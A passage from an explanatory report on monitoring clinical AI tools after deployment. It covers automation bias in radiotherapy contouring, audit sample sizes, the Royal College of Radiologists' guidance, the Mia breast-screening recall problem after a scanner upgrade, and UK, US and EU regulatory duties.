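With the map, they made 50% fewer edits in the areas where the model was most certain. Three of them also worked 14% to 33% faster, although some of that gain may have come from practice, since they always worked without the map first.

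The original contours were already good, so many of the edits that the oncologists skipped were probably unnecessary. But the study included no planted errors, so it cannot show whether they also skipped edits that were needed. The map shows how much ten versions of the model disagreed, so an area where all ten make the same mistake looks safe. The oncologists' feedback also raised a concern that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas. The map could therefore reduce unnecessary edits but increase automation bias.

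### Labels, screen design and checklists

Court and colleagues tried two ways of making wrong margins easier to spot. They first added "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the target names, and later added a reference outline for comparison. Neither improved the physicists' performance. The physicists seem to have paid little attention to the target names, perhaps because they did not expect the names to include margin information.

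Redesigning a screen worked better in the earlier study by Nealon and colleagues. Two of four trainee doctors missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes in a crowded list. After the team reorganised the list, five other trainees found every planted error. With so few people, the improvement could be due to chance.

*Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy* cites earlier studies in which checklists improved error detection. Court and colleagues also suggest a checklist, but they expect it to be less effective than default margins and a warning when someone changes them, because these could prevent the error or catch it as it is made. They have not yet tested this.

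### Training and feedback

Training alone did not prevent errors in the hazard study by Nealon and colleagues. The physicists who missed the deleted slices had watched a video about the task just beforehand.

Feedback on a person's own work may have more effect. *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring* (Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues) followed four radiographers at a cancer centre in Cyprus. For 13 of 14 structures, they edited less in routine use than staff had when the centre first evaluated the software. After the team presented these results, one radiographer's average surface Dice fell from 0.95 to 0.66 within ten days, which means much more editing. The study had no comparison group and did not check whether the extra edits were correct, so the radiographer may have gone from editing too little to editing too much.

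Clinicians also need to be able to draw a contour themselves to recognise a bad one. Nearly half of respondents to the German-language survey worried that trainees' understanding of anatomy on scans might suffer. Imperial still requires new staff to learn manual contouring before they use the software.

### Second reviews and planted errors

A second reviewer is of limited use if both people start from the same wrong contour. In Essen, Guberina and colleagues combined the corrected contours of all 13 doctors into a consensus, but 62% of the original error remained, which was not significantly better than the 70% for individual doctors. Averaging removes errors that differ between doctors, but not an error in the software's contour that they all started from.

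In a blinded review, the second person draws the contour without seeing the first version, as the experts did for Abdulkadir and colleagues. This measures accuracy fairly but takes too long to do for every patient, and even a sample would have to be large. In the example with 100 contours, the share of approved contours that are wrong rises from about 2% to 6%. A hospital would need about 290 redrawn contours in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, using the same formula for comparing two proportions as before.

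Testing clinicians with planted errors takes far fewer cases. By the same formula, about 16 planted errors in each period would be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 40% in the share that clinicians correct, though the hospital may need somewhat more because the formula is imprecise for small numbers. The hospital could put the errors into copies of past patients' scans, so that none could reach a treatment plan. It should also include correct contours, to see how often clinicians change them unnecessarily.

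Clinicians who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, which would make the results look too good. In the study by Court and colleagues, one physicist who had never commented on margins began to flag them after learning of the problem. It is not known whether regular testing would keep staff alert between tests, because both hazard studies used planted errors to measure detection, not to improve it.

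## Who must monitor the tool, and when staff are told of a problem

A warning that a tool has changed protects patients only if someone at the hospital has the job of receiving it and the authority to act on it. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, explains how radiology and oncology departments in the National Health Service (NHS) should organise this. The College is a professional body, so its guidance is advice, although parts of it describe legal duties. The College asks each department to name one person to be responsible for monitoring and to report regularly to the clinical director.

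The guidance covers AI devices that analyse images and contribute directly to diagnosis or treatment. It leaves out language models and other tools that do not use images. It would cover the chest X-ray software in the FAMOS study, but not Penn's mortality model, Duke's radiotherapy model or the system that searches notes for immunotherapy side effects. The College also has separate guidance on contouring software from 2024.

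### Four steps for a department

A department's first step is to list the software it uses. Since October 2024, UK regulations on medical radiation have required hospitals to keep a register of software that helps to interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. The register must list the company, the product, its current version, and the years in which the product was first installed and the current version went into use. The College suggests also including AI devices that work on other images, such as MRI scans.

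These entries help staff connect a sudden change in results with a software update. But they describe only the AI product, and a scanner's software can change too. A more useful inventory would also record each scanner's software version.

The second step is to decide what to monitor. The College groups the options under people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether it processes all the right images in time) and product (whether its findings are accurate). A hypothetical case in the guidance shows why monitoring accuracy alone is not enough. An emergency department uses AI to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but the tool is not approved for children. A radiographer sees an abnormality on a child's scan and assumes the tool will flag it. The child has a brain haemorrhage, and the report comes several hours late.

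An audit of the tool's accuracy in adults would not have found this problem. The department in the example keeps the tool for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list. Late results can also make an accurate tool useless. In DI Europe's *AI after deployment*, the consultant Sergey Morozov warns that AI results sometimes arrive after the radiologist has finished the report.

The third step is to collect data. Staff should compare the tool's findings with pathology results or the patient's outcome where possible, and otherwise with the radiologist's report or later scans. They should also track disagreements between the AI and the radiologist, differences between scanners, changes in the patients, and effects on later care such as follow-up scans. Between audits, they can watch quicker measures, such as the share of images that the tool flags.

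The guidance includes a sample audit for pneumothorax, in which air around the lung can make it collapse. The simple version checks every X-ray that the AI flagged. This gives the PPV but cannot reveal missed cases. The longer version also searches radiologists' reports for the condition and has an expert review each disagreement. During silent deployment, it can measure how many extra cases the AI would have added:

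Enhanced detection rate = cases found only by the AI / all confirmed cases

Even the longer version can overestimate sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax. The AI and the radiologist both find 80, the AI alone finds 5, the radiologist alone finds 10, and both miss 5. The audit counts only the 95 cases that the AI or the radiologist found, so it gives the AI's sensitivity as 85/95, or 89%, although the true figure is 85%. The enhanced detection rate is 5/95, or about 5%.

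The last step is to act on the data. Staff report incidents, discuss errors at the department's regular learning meetings and ask the supplier to explain any change in performance. A department can use the College's national register of AI devices to find other hospitals with the same product and ask whether they have seen the same fault.

### A rise in disagreement from 3% to 8%

The guidance gives one numerical example of when to act. If the AI and the radiologist disagree on 3% of pneumothorax cases in one audit and 8% in the next, the department could review those cases and monitor all pneumothorax findings more closely until it understands the cause. The guidance does not say how many cases each audit should include, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. With n cases in each audit, the standard error of the rise is

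√[(0.03 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.92) / n].

| | 100 cases per audit | 1,000 cases per audit |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements, first audit | 3 | 30 |
| Disagreements, second audit | 8 | 80 |
| Standard error of the rise | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 95% confidence interval for the rise | −1 to +11 points | +3 to +7 points |
| Probability of a rise this large if the true rate was 5.5% both times | about 8% | less than 0.001% |

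The rise may be due to chance if each audit covered 100 cases, but that is very unlikely if each covered 1,000. A department needs about 250 cases in each audit for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, according to the formula for comparing two proportions used in earlier examples.

The College's suggested response makes sense even with the smaller audit, because a radiologist could review the eight disagreements in an afternoon and learn more from them than from another 100 routine cases. If the AI was wrong in seven of them and all seven came from one scanner, that scanner would be a likely cause. If the original radiologist was wrong in most of them, the AI would not be the problem. The disagreement rate alone does not show which explanation is right, and it can fall simply because staff have come to rely on the tool.

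Suspending the tool on the same evidence would be harder to justify, because a rise of five points in an audit of 100 cases can occur even when the tool has not changed.

### Why the College leaves thresholds to each department

The College does not set national limits, so departments choose how often to audit, how many cases to include and what result requires action, depending on the clinical risk and the workload. A single national limit on the alarm rate of the Epic sepsis model, for example, would have suited few hospitals, because the model needed an alert threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another to find the same share of patients.

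When each hospital chooses its own limits, two hospitals with the same product and the same fault may respond differently. A small department may also lack a statistician to point out that 100 cases are too few. The College could reduce both problems by recommending a minimum sample size and a common way to count disagreements, while still leaving the limits to each hospital. Common definitions would also make shared audits more useful, because hospitals could combine their results.

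### A scanner upgrade that tripled an AI tool's recall rate

One of the College's examples comes from breast screening in north-east Scotland. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI tool, on 55,916 past screening examinations from NHS Grampian. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. At the manufacturer's preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

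The manufacturer then calculated a threshold of 0.2938 for this site. With that threshold, Mia would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month while the mammography machines ran their older software, and between 23.8% and 38.6% after the software was upgraded. Four machines received the upgrade at different times, and the recall rate jumped on each one when its software changed, although Mia stayed the same.

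For comparison, the first human reader's monthly recall rate was 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it, so a sudden change in the women's health could not explain Mia's results.

The recall rate of almost 50% came from the preset threshold, while the tripling appeared with the threshold set for the site. The College's summary combines the two problems and wrongly implies that the upgrade raised the rate to almost 50%. A test on local images before launch would have found the problem with the preset threshold, but only continued checks could have found the tripling.

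The manufacturer solved the problem by setting two thresholds, 0.2712 for the older machine software and 0.4319 for the newer software. This is often called recalibration, although it changed the thresholds, not the scores. The table shows the results for 45,444 examinations that the manufacturer had not used to set the new thresholds.

| | Mia, preset threshold | Mia, new thresholds | First human reader |
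|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
| Cancers flagged, of 303 found by screening | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |
| PPV | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

The new thresholds avoided 16,033 recalls but missed 21 more cancers, or one for about every 760 recalls avoided. Someone with clinical responsibility, not a software engineer alone, has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

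Setting new thresholds also takes time. The manufacturer needed 35 extra cancer cases from after the upgrade because the first set contained too few. Screening found cancer in 0.8% of examinations, so a service would need more than 4,000 examinations to find that many. In the meantime, it could choose a temporary threshold that restored the earlier recall rate. This requires no confirmed diagnoses, but it assumes that the women screened are similar to those screened before and that the tool still ranks them correctly.

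The radiologist Gerald Lip, quoted by the University of Aberdeen, said that Mia was too sensitive at first and improved markedly after the adjustment. The university's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that Mia helped the service find more cancers in a later evaluation of 10,889 women.

An update to the AI itself can have equally large effects. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital that ran the same chest CT scans through the old and new versions of a program that measures lung nodules. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size differed enough to change the follow-up. Hospitals can do this test in days because it needs no patient outcomes, though it does not show which version is right.

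### Choosing a response

The College mentions closer monitoring, extra sampling and temporary suspension as possible responses to a fall in performance. The expert group at the UK regulator, the MHRA, bases the choice on how fast and severe the drift is. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that a sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage tool may justify immediate suspension and a report to the authorities. Closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough for a slow, small drift in a screening or decision-support tool.

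This table puts five responses in order of how much they disrupt care and suggests a trigger for each.

| Response | Reasonable trigger | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | One measure crosses its warning threshold, with no sign of harm | Takes staff time and does not protect patients |
| Extra sampling | The signal continues, or it follows a software or scanner update | Takes expert time |
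| Notice to clinicians | Review confirms an error that clinicians can catch, or the possible harm is too serious to wait for confirmation | Clinicians may distrust correct results |
| Changed threshold | Staff understand the cause, and the tool still ranks patients correctly | Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed cases |
| Suspension | Serious errors that clinicians cannot reliably catch, or an unexplained failure | Patients lose the tool's benefits |

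A hospital does not have to take these steps one at a time. If an update makes a triage tool stop flagging haemorrhages, the hospital should suspend the tool the same day and investigate afterwards.

Suspending a tool helps only if care would be better without it. In late 2020, Penn's model still identified 42.5% of the patients who died within six months, and switching it off would have removed those alerts. Suspending it would have been better only if clinicians had taken the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient was doing well, and so held fewer conversations than they would have without the model.

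Some departments would struggle to work without their tool. If a hospital suspends its contouring software, staff have to outline every organ by hand, which takes longer and requires skills that newer staff may not have practised. A department should therefore decide before launching the tool who would do this work and how many patients they could manage.

### Telling clinicians too early or too late

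Most statistical warnings about a tool will be false if real drift is rare. A hospital with 50 tools and a low limit on its CUSUM charts could get about 20 false warnings a year. If clinicians were told about all of them, they might stop reading the notices or start rejecting correct results from tools that work well.

If a tool reads 100 relevant X-rays a week and the rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% is entirely due to new AI errors, it makes five more errors a week. If the department audits every three months and waits for the next audit to confirm the rise, about 65 of these extra errors will occur during the wait. Radiologists may catch most of them, but emergency doctors often treat a patient before the radiologist's report is ready.

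The rule for setting alert thresholds by harm and benefit also applies to warnings about the tool itself. If only 11% of these warnings are correct, as in the earlier example of separate monitors for each hospital, it is worth notifying clinicians immediately if a correct notice does more than about eight times as much good as a false one does harm (0.89/0.11 = 8.1). A possible failure to detect brain haemorrhages would easily meet this test, but a slight change in how software outlines a healthy organ would not, so staff could review some cases before notifying clinicians.

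A notice about a fault is more useful if it includes instructions for clinicians. When Imperial College Healthcare found that its software sometimes outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus, it could have used a notice to ask staff to check the top of that outline in every patient. Staff would not know where to look if they were told only that contouring "may be unreliable". The hospital should also tell clinicians when it has fixed the fault, or they may go on distrusting the tool.

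Staff also have to consider patients the tool has already assessed. The hospital can use the software versions and dates in the inventory to identify patients the fault may have affected and review those most likely to have come to harm.

### Duties in Britain

Manufacturers are legally responsible for post-market surveillance. Regulations made in 2024 require them to have a surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk and to monitor its performance throughout its life. These rules took effect on 16 June 2025, although the College gives the starting date as 1 October 2024.

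Hospitals are responsible for clinical governance and for monitoring the tool after deployment. The NHS standard DCB0160 covers the clinical risks of putting health software into use, and a related standard, DCB0129, covers its manufacture. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, a hospital must make sure that the supplier has a suitable surveillance system, and can ask for the plan or a summary of it. The College also suggests asking how the supplier detects drift, whether it repeats its tests after an update, and whether it collects incident reports from all its customers.

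Many hospitals run AI tools from several companies on a platform from another company. The hospital then needs to establish who produces the monitoring data and how long they keep it, so that it does not lose results as the FAMOS researchers did.

Staff should report any event that injured someone, almost did, or affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The College tells them to report it both within the hospital and to the MHRA, whose public reporting system is called Yellow Card, and not to leave this to the supplier.

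Rotalinti and colleagues place the main responsibility for managing drift on the manufacturer. Regulators generally check that manufacturers monitor their devices, rather than doing the monitoring themselves. But manufacturers often cannot see patients' outcomes. According to DI Europe, Hugh Harvey, who runs the consultancy Hardian Health, told a 2026 radiology congress that manufacturers depend on hospitals for this information and could lose their European approval without it. Nobody will notice a decline in accuracy if the hospital assumes the manufacturer is checking for it while the manufacturer waits for the hospital's data.

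### The position in the United States

US manufacturers must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. They can choose whether to report other malfunctions.

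These rules suit a device that visibly fails and injures a patient, but a model that gradually sends fewer useful alerts may never cause an event that anyone recognises as reportable.

Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve future software changes in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test them and how it will reverse an update that makes performance worse. The company can then make those changes without a new application each time, so it can repair a drifting tool faster. A hospital still has to check whether an approved update works with its own patients and scanners.

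Some decision-support software is outside device regulation altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, it must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

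Contouring and X-ray tools fail the first condition. A risk score based on health records could meet the first three, but the fourth is difficult for a model with hundreds of inputs. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules against some software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Software outside device regulation can still drift, and its maker does not have the same duty to report incidents, so the hospital's own checks matter more.

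### The position in the European Union

EU device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products continuously. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly become seriously worse, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will add duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a medical AI product is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. That covers most diagnostic imaging and decision-support software. Manufacturers will have to comply with both the AI Act and device law, and industry groups failed to win an exemption for medical devices.

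The dates changed in 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments are now in force:

- **2 December 2027:** duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use.
- **2 August 2028:** duties begin for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that this includes most AI-enabled medical devices.

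Stand-alone systems already on the market by the first date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, which may affect public hospitals with older tools.

The amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component". AI that only improves convenience or efficiency will not count as one unless its failure would endanger health. A feature that rearranges a radiologist's screen might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, while one that determines which scan the radiologist sees first probably would not.

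Once the high-risk duties apply, hospitals will themselves be legally required to monitor a system according to the manufacturer's instructions and to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. This leaves them less choice than the British guidance, which lists suspension as one option among several.

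The rules could change again before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* says several member states support a single set of rules. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on the revision in December. Member states must also agree to the text before it becomes law.

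### Models that hospitals build themselves

Several of the hospitals in the earlier cases, including Penn, Duke, Princess Margaret and Mass General Brigham, built the models they used or tested. When a hospital builds its own model, no outside manufacturer collects complaints, compares hospitals or announces faults, so the hospital has to do that work as well as its own.

In the EU, a hospital can make and use its own device without meeting most requirements of device law if it meets several conditions. It must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, review its experience with the device, correct any faults and not transfer the device to another organisation. Because no independent body has to assess such a device, it would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act's rule for medical products. But the Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems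 as high-risk, so a hospital that built one could still have duties from December 2027.

Medical device law in Great Britain mainly covers products that a company places on the market. It has generally not covered a model that an NHS trust builds and uses only for its own patients. The trust would still need to manage clinical risk as both the maker and the user of the software.

The US position is less clear. The exemption for decision support can cover a hospital's own model if the model meets the four conditions. For other models, hospitals have mostly relied on internal review, and the FDA has concentrated on companies that sell devices. A hospital that offered its model to others would look much more like a manufacturer.

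### Monitoring plans and incident reports

One review found a documented plan for monitoring after installation for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA. The other 91% may still receive some monitoring, since a company can monitor a product without publicly documenting how. But a hospital cannot assume that a plan exists, so it has good reason to ask for one before signing a contract.

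Incident databases are a poor substitute for monitoring the tool, but a hospital can use them to look for faults that others have found in the same product. The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. A few detailed reports that software has misplaced an organ outline may justify an immediate check.

The reports cannot show how often a fault occurs, because nobody records how many times people used the device without a problem. If one product has 12 reports and another has 3, the first may be less safe, or it may have ten times as many users. Hospitals also differ in how readily they report, and one event can lead to several reports.

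Drift is especially unlikely to appear in these databases. A clinician at Penn whose patient died without an alert saw nothing unusual, because the model had always missed many deaths. Researchers found the decline only by comparing thousands of patients. Errors that staff correct before treatment may also go unreported. The absence of reports about a product is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

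### Reviewing every tool at a cancer centre

A hospital with dozens of tools needs a way to decide which ones to check most closely. Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York has a committee that reviews AI tools before and after they go into use. It considers legal and ethical questions, whether staff adopt the tool, and how well the tool performs. In 2025 the centre reported that it had registered, evaluated and monitored 26 AI models and two pilots of software that drafts notes from conversations with patients. It had also reviewed 33 nomograms, which are simpler formulas for estimating a patient's risk.

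These figures show how much the committee reviewed, not whether patients were safer as a result. Auditing 250 cases per tool every three months, at five minutes a case, would take about 5,100 hours a year for all 61 tools, or the full working time of three people. Few hospitals could spare that much staff time. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore advises regular audits for tools whose errors could cause the most harm and lighter checks for the rest.
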